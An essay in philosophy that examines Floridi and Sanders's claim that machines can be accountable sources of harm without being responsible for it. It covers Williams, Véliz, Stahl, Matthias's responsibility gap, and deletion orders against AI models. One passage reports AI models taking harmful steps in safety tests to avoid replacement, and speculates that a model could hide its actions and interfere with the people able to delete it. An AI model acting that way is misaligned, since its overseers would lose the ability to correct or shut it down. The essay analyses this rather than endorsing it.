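Oedipus's ignorance does not excuse everything he did. At the crossroads he killed a man and the man's attendants in a rage, knowing that he was killing people. He is not responsible for patricide, but he may well be responsible for homicide. Aristotle traced his misfortune to *hamartia*, a Greek word that can mean either a moral failing or a mistake, and critics long looked for a moral failing.

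Floridi's definition of the tragic is also too broad. In his view, a machine is always accountable for the harm it causes and never responsible for it, so the same tension would be present every time a mail filter lost a letter, which nobody finds tragic. Tragedy seems to need someone who learns what he has done and finds it unbearable.

Floridi calls Oedipus's self-blinding a symbolic gesture against the knowledge of his inescapable state. *I am Oedipus*, a study of identity in Sophocles's play, treats it instead as the act through which Oedipus becomes, in the critic Alister Cameron's phrase, the "actor of his own fate". In lines 1331 and 1332, Oedipus insists that he alone struck his eyes, with his own hand. He is claiming authorship of something he did knowingly, which makes him a poor example of authorship without knowledge.

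### Agent-regret

Bernard Williams gave a better account of how Oedipus is still connected to his deeds even though he is not to blame for them. In a 1976 essay on moral luck, he imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. A passenger in the cab may be horrified, but only the driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, because he was the one who hit the child. This feeling often brings a wish to make amends. The driver's friends will rightly tell him that it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and thought no more about it.

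Williams later wrote, in a similar spirit, that the terrible thing that happened to Oedipus, through no fault of his own, was that he did what he did. In *Oedipus at Colonus*, Oedipus, now old, says that he suffered his deeds more than he acted them, which sounds like a denial that the deeds were his. *I suffered my deeds more than I acted them* (Han-Pile, 2025) explains this line with the help of Hegel before turning to Williams's interpretation.

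On this reading, Floridi is right that something morally important remains after a person is excused, and that it belongs to the person who was the source of the harm. An excused driver is still in a different moral position from a bystander. This supports separating accountability from responsibility more than Floridi's own account of Oedipus does.

Agent-regret does not help machines nearly as much. Suppose that a driverless lorry hits the child. The lorry was involved in the death in a way that the car behind it was not, and source accountability requires nothing more. But agent-regret is about what that involvement means to whoever has to live with it. A human driver will remember the street, wonder whether he may write to the parents, and perhaps do so. A program could write the letter, but the parents might reasonably find that worse than silence. A machine can therefore be a source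 of harm, which is all the rival reading needs, but everything Williams adds is beyond it unless it has some kind of inner life, so if anyone feels agent-regret about the driverless lorry, it will be the engineers.

### Does accountability need consciousness?

Some philosophers think the missing inner life settles the matter. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma begins by defining agents as things that have intentions and perform acts. A dog is an agent even though it cannot deliberate about reasons, but a tree is not, because growing leaves is not an act.

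A moral agent must also be accountable for its acts, which Himma says is generally thought to require two capacities. The first is the capacity to choose freely, which a man lacks if someone has injected him with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. The second is knowing right from wrong, which means having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant and applying it in clear cases. A current chatbot can tell you that it is wrong to set fire to a person and which facts make it wrong, so it seems to have at least some of this second capacity. But Himma thinks that both capacities presuppose consciousness. He says praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame.

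Most of Himma's objection is to Floridi's word "accountable", not to his separation of accountability from responsibility. Floridi agrees that a machine is not accountable in Himma's sense, and whether the machine on the ward can feel shame has no bearing on whether it gave the fatal dose. Himma's starting premise is a more serious problem for Floridi. If only beings with intentions can act, a machine without intentions cannot be the source of a morally qualifiable action. The separation would then apply to the rescue dog, which acts but is not to blame, and not to the machine. Floridi would reply that acting does not require intentional states, but his three examples cannot prove this, because children, dogs and Oedipus all have intentions.

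*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) responds directly to Floridi and Sanders. Philosophers of mind use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one but experiences nothing. Véliz imagines a moral zombie, which gives to charity and betrays its friends as people do but feels no remorse or sympathy. She argues that algorithms are partial versions of this creature, because they help decide who gets a job or goes to jail but experience nothing.

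She thinks that moral agents have to respond to reasons as reasons, and that this takes sentience, meaning at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. If a woman asks a zombie that has never felt pain to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, it is doubtful that the zombie moves for that reason. The "values" of something that feels nothing are at most items on a list with numbers attached. Her real-world example is the software that for-profit colleges in the United States use to find customers. It looks for people in the poorest postcodes who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans, without considering whether this is right or being able to refuse.

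Part of Véliz's argument is now dated. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that one can only program it. People now argue with chatbots in ordinary English, and the chatbots sometimes change their answers or refuse a request. She could say that a typed reason is still only an instruction to the program, as she says about a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping. But the difference between persuading and programming no longer shows in how the machine behaves, so her case now depends much more on sentience.

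Véliz replies directly to the separation of accountability from responsibility by arguing that morality is about evaluation, so identifying a moral agent already means identifying someone we can evaluate as responsible. Floridi's examples were meant to break this link, but she does not discuss them. She also uses "accountable" to mean answerable to others and open to blame. Floridi could accept her use of both terms and still claim that something can be the source of an evil without being to blame for it. Véliz comes close to granting this claim when she writes that the power to have a moral impact is independent of sentience. She adds that hurricanes also have this power, but Floridi can answer that hurricanes do not change their own rules.

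One of her own cases gives him some support. Following the philosopher Neil Levy, she doubts that psychopaths are full moral agents, because they cannot appreciate moral reasons. She explains this by treating sentience as necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. If a psychopath attacks someone, the police still need to establish that he did it and stop him from doing it again, and it is natural to say that he did something terrible. He is a human example of someone who does evil without being fully open to blame, and arguably a better one than Oedipus because he has no ordinary excuse.

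Véliz's strongest argument is the practical one that calling algorithms moral agents gains us nothing and lets the people who designed, commissioned and supervised them escape responsibility. Punishing a robot would be only for show. Her argument is a reason to call blameless sources of harm something other than moral agents, but it does not show that being the source and being to blame are the same thing. Brey uses the term "moral factor" for any component of a network that has moral implications. The term would suit the college software well, since it implies that the software matters morally but not that it must answer for harm. But a locked door can be a moral factor too, so a hospital would still need to say which factors keep changing and need watching.

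### An example without a mind

Floridi's examples do weaken the argument that a machine cannot be a moral agent because nobody could blame it. Nobody blames the three-year-old either, and her parents are not confused when they tell her that she did something wrong.

But the girl, the dog and Oedipus all have minds. To extend his argument to machines, Floridi needs an example of something without a mind that people still regard as a source of good or evil in a stronger sense than a flood is. He mentions companies, which people do hold accountable for pollution. But a company has people in it who can explain what it did and feel ashamed of it.

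The immune system may be a closer match. It responds to infection, changes state without outside prompting, and reacts differently to the same germ after a vaccination. It saves lives, but in some autoimmune diseases it kills. As doctors describe it, the immune system seems to meet all of Floridi's conditions, so he would have to count it as a moral agent or explain why not. Doctors monitor it, suppress it and sometimes destroy and replace it, and have never needed to call it accountable.

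## The antivirus model: monitoring, disconnecting and deleting agents

In a chapter of *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014), edited by Kroes and Verbeek, Floridi proposes a list of measures for dealing with machines that do evil. He takes the list from the ways people punish one another, but the intervention is similar to suppressing a patient's immune system, which doctors do as treatment rather than punishment.

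People who break accepted conventions may face mild social censure, isolation or capital punishment. Censure aims to change and monitor their behaviour, and isolation has similar aims. For artificial agents, Floridi replaces censure with monitoring and modification, which he also calls "maintenance", isolation with removal to a disconnected part of the infosphere, and capital punishment with deletion without backup. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, report the same three steps from the 2004 paper, with "cyberspace" in place of "infosphere".

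The company whose mail filter misfiled 31 messages in 1,000 could start by having staff check the filter's decisions every day and undo the rules it had learned from careless users. If the error rate stayed above 2 per cent, they could move the filter to a test server, where it would sort copies of old messages and could not hide anyone's mail. If it still failed, they could delete it and all its copies.

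Floridi recommends dealing directly with the agent because he thinks the idea of its "creator" may be neither appropriate nor well defined. This part of the proposal is attractive because the staff can stop the filter from hiding mail before anyone has worked out whether a programmer, a supplier or a user's bad corrections caused the fault.

For people, the three measures run from mild to severe because each is worse for the offender than the one before. That order makes less sense for a filter, since heavy retraining may leave little of the original, whereas a disconnected filter is unchanged and can be reconnected. The measures differ mainly in how easily people can reverse them, and only deletion without backup is final. Such deletion can also destroy evidence. If a machine gave a patient a fatal dose and the hospital erased it that same night, the staff might never be able to tell the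 family why the death happened. The hospital would do better to disconnect the machine, copy its records and decide about deletion later.

### The comparison with antivirus software

Floridi observes that his three steps are close to what ordinary antivirus software does. An antivirus program runs without waiting for a command, and when it finds an infected file it usually offers to notify the user, repair the file, quarantine it, or delete it with or without a backup. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* cites a 2003 version of Norton AntiVirus. Floridi calls antivirus programs "almost agent-like" because they lack only adaptability at the obvious level of abstraction.

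The comparison makes censure look much less strange. People quarantine an infected file without asking whether it meant any harm, and the file may be a good letter that a virus has infected. The choice of responses is also sensible, because antivirus programs sometimes flag healthy files and users can restore a file from quarantine.

But an antivirus program protects a computer by acting on files stored there. A customer whose message vanished cannot quarantine a filter that runs on the company's server. Scanning the filter's code would not necessarily help either. A traditional scanner looks for code already identified as harmful, but the filter counts as bad because of its results over 1,000 messages. Somebody has to measure those results, and somebody with power over the company has to act on them.

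### Codes, registers and police

Floridi suggests institutions for this purpose, starting from the rules that already bind software engineers. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery has two rules on compliance. One requires members to uphold and promote the code, and the other treats a violation as inconsistent with membership. Floridi thinks that both make sense for artificial agents, although he admits that nobody seems to have considered asking software to promote a code. Applying the membership rule to agents would require a list of members, from which somebody would remove any agent found to be unethical.

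He supports common standards with a comparison to chess, where he says the international federation, FIDE, rates all players on the Elo scale, whether human or artificial. The comparison works for measurement, because a chess rating, like his threshold, depends only on results. But being struck off a register is meant to be a sanction, which a low rating is not.

For a human engineer, expulsion means disgrace and perhaps the loss of work. A program would feel no disgrace, so a register of agents would have to work by warning customers and regulators, as a list of recalled cars does. That could be very useful, but it would require a rule for when an altered program is still the same member. Engineers might retrain the expelled filter over a weekend and sell it under another name. A human member who changes her name is still the same person, but it is unclear what makes a retrained filter the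 same filter.

Floridi also raises the possibility of agencies to police artificial agents. He argues that human societies developed police, courts and prisons as dealings between people became more complex and less immediate, and that the web may have brought us to a similar point. He regrets that the suggestion might sound like science fiction, but it sounds less so if one thinks of inspectors who test software and can order a company to withdraw it. Those orders would go to the company, though, which partly undoes the plan of dealing directly with the agent.

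### Is censure a kind of punishment?

Floridi models his three measures (monitoring, disconnecting and deleting agents) on punishments, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that re-engineering a program is no more a punishment than raising a river's banks.

Floridi remarks that re-engineering a person could be a rather nasty way of punishing her. The same measure can be a punishment for one agent and a repair for another. On Hart's definition, punishment must involve pain or other consequences normally considered unpleasant, and the authorities must impose it on an offender for an offence. Moving a filter to a test server is not unpleasant for the filter, as far as anyone knows. So Floridi can consistently borrow measures from punishment while denying that they are punishments when people apply them to machines.

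If that is what he is doing, neither the justifications for punishment nor the restrictions on it apply to the measures he lists. A court may not jail a nurse because she might have given the wrong drug, but a hospital may switch off a machine on the same suspicion, without a trial and without asking whether the measure is proportionate to the offence. The hospital's reasons for caution concern people, such as the patients the machine would have cured, and not the machine.

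Philosophers of punishment usually discuss five aims. Retribution gives wrongdoers the hardship they deserve. Deterrence discourages offences through the threat of a penalty. Incapacitation prevents an offender from offending again, and reform changes the offender for the better. Public condemnation declares that the act was wrong. Each of Floridi's steps serves some, but not all, of these aims when applied to a machine.

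| Aim | Monitoring and modification | Disconnection | Deletion without backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retribution | No | No | No |
| Deterrence of the machine | Not by threat, though training can change what it does | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Incapacitation | Partly, if engineers remove the harmful ability | Yes, if no copy stays connected | Yes, if no copy survives |
| Reform | Yes | Only by giving engineers time to work | No |
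| Public condemnation | Only if somebody announces it | Only if somebody announces it | Only if somebody announces it |

Of the aims of punishment, incapacitation applies best to machines. Disconnecting an agent can isolate it more completely than prison isolates a person. But this requires finding every copy of the agent, which is much harder than locating a prisoner.

Reform is also still possible, but it works differently. A court that hopes to reform a thief hopes she will come to see why stealing is wrong. Engineers who retrain a filter change its rules directly, and the filter need not understand anything. Some people would call this repair rather than reform, but the name will matter little to the customer whose letters now arrive.

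If Floridi is right that blame does not apply to machines, retribution against them is unjustified, because something that cannot be blamed does not deserve hardship. Many people may still want retribution after a death, and this wish matters a good deal in debates over autonomous weapons.

Condemnation is more complicated because it has several audiences. A government that publicly bans a program tells the victims that it takes their injury seriously, and tells other companies what it will not accept. The program does not have to understand any of this. The risk is that the public blames the program and stops asking about the people who chose to use it.

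### Why a threat of deletion may not deter

Deterrence is the aim most likely to be misunderstood. According to Stahl's *Responsible computers?* (2006), a threat works only if the person threatened can foresee the consequences of an act, compare them with its benefits and refrain if the result is negative. The person also needs emotions to turn that calculation into behaviour. Stahl notes that computers calculate better than people but have no fear, so a threat cannot influence them the way it influences us.

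Many programs do learn from penalties. An engineer can assign a low score to each harmful act during training, and an algorithm then alters the program so that it acts differently. But the program need not have anticipated the score or minded it. In the table's terms, this is modification. It also doesn't help with other programs, because the filter at another firm learns nothing when this one is deleted.

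Schmitz and Bryson make a stronger argument, which does not depend on whether machines can feel. They write that government offices can give officials power over other people because officials respond to discipline. An official values her rank, income and freedom, and nobody can remove these concerns overnight. Designers can easily build an AI system that responds to incentives, but its developers, its operators or a hostile hacker can just as easily add or erase a "fear" of deletion.

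This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to control machines by threatening them, because the effect of the threat depends on people who may have something to hide. A company could publicly accept that the authorities may delete its trading program, and privately adjust the program so that the threat did not affect its behavior. People can also become indifferent to punishment, through despair or drugs for example, but their employers cannot normally make them so by editing a file.

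Schmitz and Bryson therefore describe Floridi and Sanders's three steps as simple takedowns, like those of cybersecurity systems. They see little value in calling fly-swatting an attribution of responsibility, or in calling flies moral agents. Floridi could accept most of this, since he does not claim that censure attributes responsibility. Schmitz and Bryson object mainly to the vocabulary. They grant that the structure of his model does not contradict theirs, since humans steer and oversee the machines in both.

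They think the vocabulary can do damage. They use the term "ethics sink" for a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistakenly treated something as a moral agent. They warn that mistaking measures of censure for punishments that deter can create one. Suppose a benefits office uses a program that wrongly stops payments to several hundred families, and the minister announces that the office has deleted it. It sounds as if the culprit has been punished, and the official who bought the program without testing it keeps her job and buys another program.

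Schmitz and Bryson offer no evidence that officials or voters reason this way, so the warning is a plausible conjecture. It is an objection to announcing the deletion as though somebody had answered for the harm, not to deleting the program.

Their remedy is to design offices so that the question of blaming the program does not arise. They propose keeping clear and just lines of accountability that run to human beings, and making sure that people who work with an AI system can verify that it works correctly. They would also introduce AI only where it does not weaken an office's legitimacy or its care for the long term. Officials can verify a program's work without understanding its inner workings. If a program highlights where two documents disagree, for example, an official can read both and check. They also mention the risk, which Madeleine Elish identified in 2019, that an overseer becomes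 a "moral crumple zone" and takes the blame for a system she had no real power to steer. The official named as responsible therefore also needs the time and authority to stop the program.

### What exactly should people delete?

Floridi's final step, deletion, does not specify what is deleted. With a modern neural network, it could be a single run, meaning one copy of the program working on one task, or a product, such as a chatbot or a mail filter. It could also be the weights, the numbers that the network learns in training and that largely determine how it responds.

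Menace, the matchbox machine that learns noughts and crosses, illustrates the differences. Its owner can abandon a game halfway through, put all 304 boxes in a cupboard, or tip out the beads. Abandoning a game doesn't change how Menace plays the next one. Tipping out the beads destroys everything it has learned, but an owner who has kept the rules and a bag of beads can train it again.

On Floridi's account, Menace is an agent only for someone who watches a series of games, because nobody can see it adapt within a single game. Ending one game therefore does not stop the agent. With many current language models, the weights usually stay fixed during use, but a single run can change how it responds as a conversation goes on. If adaptability makes something an agent, the run is a better candidate than the stored weights, which do nothing until someone loads them into a computer.

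Capital punishment is then a poor comparison for either ending a run or deleting the weights. Ending the run that did harm may leave thousands of others with the same weights at work, each as likely to do the same thing in the same circumstances. Deleting the weights ends all of them, including those that did nothing wrong. That is more like withdrawing a drug after one batch has killed someone, when the manufacturer knows that every batch has the same formula.

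Short of deleting a model, engineers can block it from giving certain answers or try "machine unlearning", which removes the traces of chosen training data and aims to leave the rest of the model working. Floridi has more recently argued for unlearning in disputes over privacy and copyright because he considers deleting the whole model too extreme. Unlearning would count as modification in his own scheme.

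### Deletion orders and preserved weights

Governments have ordered companies to delete trained models, though for reasons that have little to do with censuring a machine. The Californian company Everalbum ran Ever, a free app for storing and editing photos. In 2021 it settled with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law (FTC, 2021). The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' uploads.

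The FTC alleged that Everalbum had turned on face recognition automatically for mobile users, who could turn it off only in three US states and the European Union. It also alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who left but kept them indefinitely. According to the lawyers Millar and Marshall, the company allegedly combined these photos with millions of others from public sources between 2017 and 2019, and sold the resulting face-recognition services to businesses. They describe the order slightly more narrowly than the FTC's summary does, as covering models that the company developed from users' photos without their explicit consent.

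The FTC reported that its five commissioners unanimously accepted the settlement. A legal note on JD Supra, a site for law firms' commentary, called the deletion of the algorithms an exceptional step. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a similar case over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children. It had to destroy algorithms derived from data collected from children under 13 without their parents' permission.

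The government did not need to show in either case that a model had behaved badly. Everalbum's software may have recognised faces very accurately. The complaint was that the company had obtained the photos by deceiving people, and would still benefit if it deleted them but kept the software it had built from them. In Floridi's terms, nobody had found an agent whose errors exceeded its tolerance. The order was closer to confiscating the proceeds of an offence than to capital punishment.

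Deterrence makes sense here because companies can do the calculation that Stahl describes. A manager deciding whether to train a model on doubtful data now has to consider that she may lose the model as well as the data. Condemnation makes sense too, since the company is a fitting target for it. The settlement also left the company with a duty to answer. According to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the company had to report on its compliance after a year. The FTC agreed to publish that report after the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, asked it to. Publication matters because outsiders cannot easily check that a company has deleted every copy of a file.

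Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took the opposite course in November 2025, when it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It would still withdraw old models from use. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had taken harmful steps in safety tests to avoid being replaced. Its other reasons were that some users value particular models, that researchers can learn from old ones, and that models might conceivably have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

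A model retired under this policy is in roughly the same position as Floridi's disconnected agent, although it need not have done anything wrong. Preserving the weights also keeps the evidence in case somebody later wants to know why the model acted as it did. But a company that keeps a dangerous model has to guard it, because a thief could run it again. An order like the one against Everalbum would presumably override a promise to preserve the weights, at least if a court enforced it.

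The tests that Anthropic mentioned complicate the argument about deterrence. A model that acts to avoid replacement is in some sense responding to the prospect, whether or not it feels anything. But it can avoid deletion either by behaving well or by hiding what it did and interfering with the people who might delete it. Human criminals have the same choice, and the law deals with this partly by punishing the cover-up. A machine that already faces deletion cannot be threatened with a heavier penalty, so making deletion more frightening to machines might make them less safe. The possibility that models have experiences raises a separate difficulty for Floridi, because his claim that censure is not punishment holds only if censure does not hurt.

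### Stahl and Tigard on holding machines to account

Stahl accepts nearly everything that critics say about computers but still thinks that people should sometimes hold them to account. In his view, people ascribe responsibility to one another to bring about outcomes that society wants, usually by attaching rewards or punishments. The traditional conditions for responsibility, such as knowledge, freedom and emotion, matter because sanctions would not normally work without them. If sanctioning a computer produced the desired result without those conditions, he argues, there would be a good reason to do it.

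He acknowledges that although it may be useful to treat computers as responsible, it does not follow that they are. So he introduces the term "quasi-responsibility" for an ascription that links a subject to an outcome in order to impose sanctions, whether or not the subject is a person or an agent. He adapts the term from the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who wrote of the "quasi-agency" of nations.

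Stahl supports the ascription of responsibility by pointing out that machines make what look like decisions. A red light and a policeman can both make a driver stop, with the same consequences for traffic. Using Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction, Stahl says it is useful to speak of computers deciding at a level that includes only social consequences. But nobody wants to hold a traffic light responsible for anything, which shows that the argument depends less on the word "decide" than on the claim about useful results.

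Stahl's main example is more persuasive. A multinational company runs on a planning system that collects data, models markets and shapes decisions, some of which put people out of work. Thousands of people have contributed to the system, and nobody can trace a result to any one of them. Stahl suggests that people could attach blame or financial liability to the system itself. Users might then abandon it, or the law might "sentence" it to death by forbidding its use. He calls this a mid-range solution because its scale falls between blaming an individual and reforming society.

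Stahl admits that all these sanctions eventually fall on people, such as the chief executive, shareholders, users and vendor. This raises the question of what holding the computer quasi-responsible achieves. Regulators already ban unsafe toys without calling the toys quasi-responsible. His best answer is that nobody has to establish individual fault before acting, but the same is true of banning a toy. Financial liability fits even less well, because a planning system has no money.

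The sanction may also harm the wrong people. If a court banned the planning system, the clerks who relied on it might lose their jobs, while the executive who insisted on buying it had already left. Stahl does not want quasi-responsibility to excuse anyone. He thinks it should help people make further ascriptions of responsibility, and he calls for institutions that allow designers, programmers, managers and users to be held accountable. He leaves open perhaps the hardest question, how to divide responsibility between them and the computer. He also does not settle whether "the computer" means the hardware, the software or both, which is a gap in a theory that allows computers to be sentenced to death.

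Quasi-responsibility could therefore help to prevent an ethics sink, as Stahl hopes, if a ban on the planning system led to an inquiry into who had bought it and why. But if people were satisfied with the ban alone, it would create the ethics sink that Schmitz and Bryson fear.

Daniel Tigard, in *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (2021), also defends holding machines responsible. Stahl's defense rests on the effects of the practice, but Tigard argues that holding someone responsible can take different forms and that people can extend some of them to machines. In one influential division, the philosopher David Shoemaker distinguishes three forms. We can treat an act as a reflection of someone's character, ask her to justify it, or make demands of her and respond with anger and sanctions when she ignores them.

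A current chatbot seems to allow something like each of these. If it tells a patient the wrong dose, she can say that it is careless with numbers, ask why it gave that figure, and tell it sternly that the mistake could have killed her. It may well apologise and give the right dose. This is much more like an exchange between people than deleting a mail filter is, and an account of responsibility that focuses on forms can explain why the exchange does not feel absurd.

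But the chatbot's explanation may not describe how it arrived at the figure, and its apology may not carry over to later conversations. Unless the chatbot stores what happened or engineers change the model, it will answer the next patient who asks the same question as if nobody had corrected it. A nurse would be expected to remember the reprimand on the next ward. For the chatbot, that part of being held to account falls to the company, which has to read the complaint and decide what to change.

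## Matthias's learning machines: does an accountable machine close the responsibility gap?

A company can correct a chatbot that gave a patient the wrong dose without first deciding who, if anyone, was to blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that nobody would be to blame for the harm some machines cause, because those that keep learning after they leave the factory escape the control of everyone who would normally be responsible for them.

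### Control and the operating manual

Matthias starts from the premise that it is unjust to hold a person responsible for something she could not control. He takes control to include knowing the facts and choosing freely among suitable alternatives. He leaves determinism aside because people would still have to decide whom to hold responsible whether or not it is true. For most of the paper he also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes his conclusion broader than his argument supports.

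With an ordinary machine, control passes from the maker to the operator through the operating manual. The maker lists what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict its behavior and decide how to use it. When she switches it on and follows the manual, she accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something the manual does not cover, the maker is responsible. The manual can be common knowledge. Everyone knows how a candle behaves, so a man who burns down his house with one is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

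Sometimes nobody is responsible for a loss. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost through taxes or insurance. Matthias accepts that such blameless losses already happen, but he thinks learning machines will make them much more common.

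1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine has this control because he fixes how it behaves, and the manual passes it to the operator.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so nobody at the factory can write down what it will do.
4. The operator therefore cannot predict its behaviour. The maker cannot either, because the changes depend on what the machine meets after he has sold it.
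5. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what the machine does as a result of learning.
6. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Most of the paper supports the fourth step. In a conventional program, the programmer writes every statement, so any error is hers and she can find it. An expert system draws conclusions from stored rules. The programmer no longer dictates the order in which it applies them, but she can still read and correct them. A neural network has no rules to read, only a large table of numbers, so she has to test it to find out what it has learned. With reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, the learning often continues while the machine is at work. Her tests then go out of date, and she has to permit errors because the machine learns by making them. In genetic programming,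 a simulated evolution writes the program instead of the programmer. An autonomous agent may also act where she cannot see it, so that she hears of a fault only much later.

In replying to Floridi and Sanders, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* sorts agents by whether the table that controls them is unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. A designer has to choose one of these, which suggests a difficulty for Matthias. If she lets a machine rewrite its own table, she gives up control over what it does next, but she controlled the decision to give it up.

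Many current systems fall in the middle of Matthias's progression. The developer of a language model usually stops changing its weights before release so, unlike the maker of a machine that keeps learning in use, she can test the version that people will use. But she cannot test everything that users will type. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, claiming that it is hard to blame one individual because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over them. Matthias needs a stronger claim, since a rider can be blamed for harm done by a horse without having complete control of it. He has to show that nobody has enough control, and that blaming anyone at all would be unfair.

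Matthias thinks that statistics cannot restore the control that makers have lost. Even if 97 per cent of elevators come within 1 per cent of their best performance, this guarantees nothing about a particular elevator on a particular morning. Floridi's 2 per cent tolerance for a mail filter is a similar figure, so Matthias would presumably say that it cannot settle who is responsible for a lost letter. Whether he is right depends on what the person is supposed to be responsible for. The maker of the elevators can predict that some passengers will wait too long, though not which ones, and he sells the elevators knowing this.

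### Who could still be responsible in Matthias's four cases?

In Matthias's first case, the Mars vehicle has a program that learns. The vehicle stores a video image of each stretch of ground with an estimate of how hard it was to cross, and steers around ground that resembles the difficult stretches. Later, it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was suitable, that he implemented it correctly and that the vehicle relied on data it had gathered on Mars.

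Both excuses seem good. But the mission's managers chose to let the vehicle steer itself, presumably because steering it from Earth would have been worse. They can explain that choice, and if it was reasonable, they have nothing to apologise for. The accident hurt nobody, so it is hardly more troubling than the loss in the sandstorm.

In the second case, elevators in a tall office building learn from the traffic to keep waiting times short. One of them leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. Matthias thinks the manufacturer is not responsible, because the elevator had altered its own settings to suit the building and nobody could have predicted that particular wait. He concedes in a note that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but calls this a different point.

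The concession matters more than he acknowledges. A program that minimises passengers' total waiting time may do so by neglecting one of them, and an engineer can foresee this without knowing who the passenger will be. She could set a limit, such as five minutes, after which a car goes to the waiting passenger whatever the program has learned. If she never thought of setting one, she was arguably careless.

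The third case is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images, for use in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely but did much less to prevent false alarms, which can cause patients great distress and expense. Matthias excuses the programmer because he did the best he could. But nothing here escaped the programmer's control. He decided which kind of error to make more likely, and Matthias says the decision was correct. The programmer is responsible for that decision and deserves some credit for it.

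Matthias rejects the idea that a human expert should check every diagnosis, because the program is meant for places that have no expert. A clinic could still send only the positive samples to a distant pathologist. If it could afford this and did not do it, its managers would bear some responsibility when a healthy patient was treated.

The last case involves AIBO, a robot dog that Sony began selling in 1999. Matthias imagines an advanced version that adjusts its own gait, discovers that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents, or nobody, and leaves the questions open. The manufacturer is surely the first candidate, because it sold a children's toy that could teach itself to run and did not limit its speed. Even without predicting galloping, it could have foreseen that a robot rewarded for efficiency might start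 to move in ways dangerous to a toddler. The parents might share the responsibility if they had ignored a clear warning.

Matthias shows that nobody controlled the particular event in these cases. But in each one, somebody had made an earlier choice that exposed other people, or an expensive vehicle, to the risk of that kind of event. Floridi's definitions needed a similar change to handle the supervisor who left a trainee alone with a drug pump.

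Matthias can reply that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. That would often be a good defence, but someone who defends a risk by saying that every alternative was worse is claiming that she chose well, which implies that she had a choice. Similarly, there is no responsibility gap when a surgeon operates knowing that one patient in a hundred will die of the operation.

A gap does remain where nobody could reasonably have foreseen even the kind of harm that occurred. Such cases are likely while a technology is new, but there are fewer of them than Matthias describes. They also become rarer with experience, as the case of the experimental worm suggests.

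### Two papers from 2004

Floridi and Sanders's artificial agents and Matthias's learning machines are largely the same things, since both can change the rules they act on. The cancer program may be an exception, because it seems to finish learning before any clinic uses it. An observer in the clinic would not see it adapt, so on Floridi and Sanders's definitions it would not be accountable for its false alarms.

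Floridi and Sanders count it as an advantage that people can stop the regress of looking for a responsible person, while Matthias regards the absence of such a person as a threat to a society's moral framework and to the idea of liability in law.

Part of the explanation is that Floridi and Matthias have different obstacles in mind. Floridi's is the difficulty of tracing the right person. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, distinguish this kind of difficulty from Matthias's. If you step in chewing gum, somebody is to blame for dropping it, even if you never find out who. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized near Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, several people were at fault, including a crew member who had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and the hard part was working out each person's share. In Matthias's gap, nobody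 is to blame. Even if a single programmer had written all the software for the robot dog and her name were on the box, he would excuse her for the child's injury.

Treating the machine as the source of harm helps when a responsible person exists but is hard to trace, because people can stop the machine while they look for her. But it cannot provide a responsible person when there is none. Matthias already concludes that some errors "must be attributed to the machine itself" rather than to its designer or operator, and this is why he thinks there is a gap. Calling the machine accountable, as Floridi and Sanders do, therefore describes the situation that worries him without resolving it.

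Matthias adds in a note that his argument does not depend on whether the machines are really intelligent, because the gap concerns "the human part of the human–machine relationship". By the same reasoning, it does not depend on whether they are moral agents. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), a study of how groups make decisions, reports a common view that a gap follows if people deny moral agency to autonomous systems. Granting agency would close the gap if agency brought responsibility with it, but Floridi and Sanders grant machines agency without responsibility, which leaves the gap unchanged.

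Floridi and Sanders could reply that they wanted people to deal with the harm, not to find somebody to blame. That aim is sensible, but Matthias's sixth step makes it harder to achieve, because it is difficult to disconnect a system that people cannot do without. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares an AI system embedded in critical infrastructure, such as one directing financial transactions, with a bank that is "too big to fail". A company can take a mail filter offline the afternoon its errors pass 2 per cent, but taking a payment system offline might do more damage than its errors did.

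### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias uses "responsible" to mean either that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs, or that she is a fitting target for resentment and praise. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think such different things need separate treatment, so they distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Source accountability bears on each gap differently.

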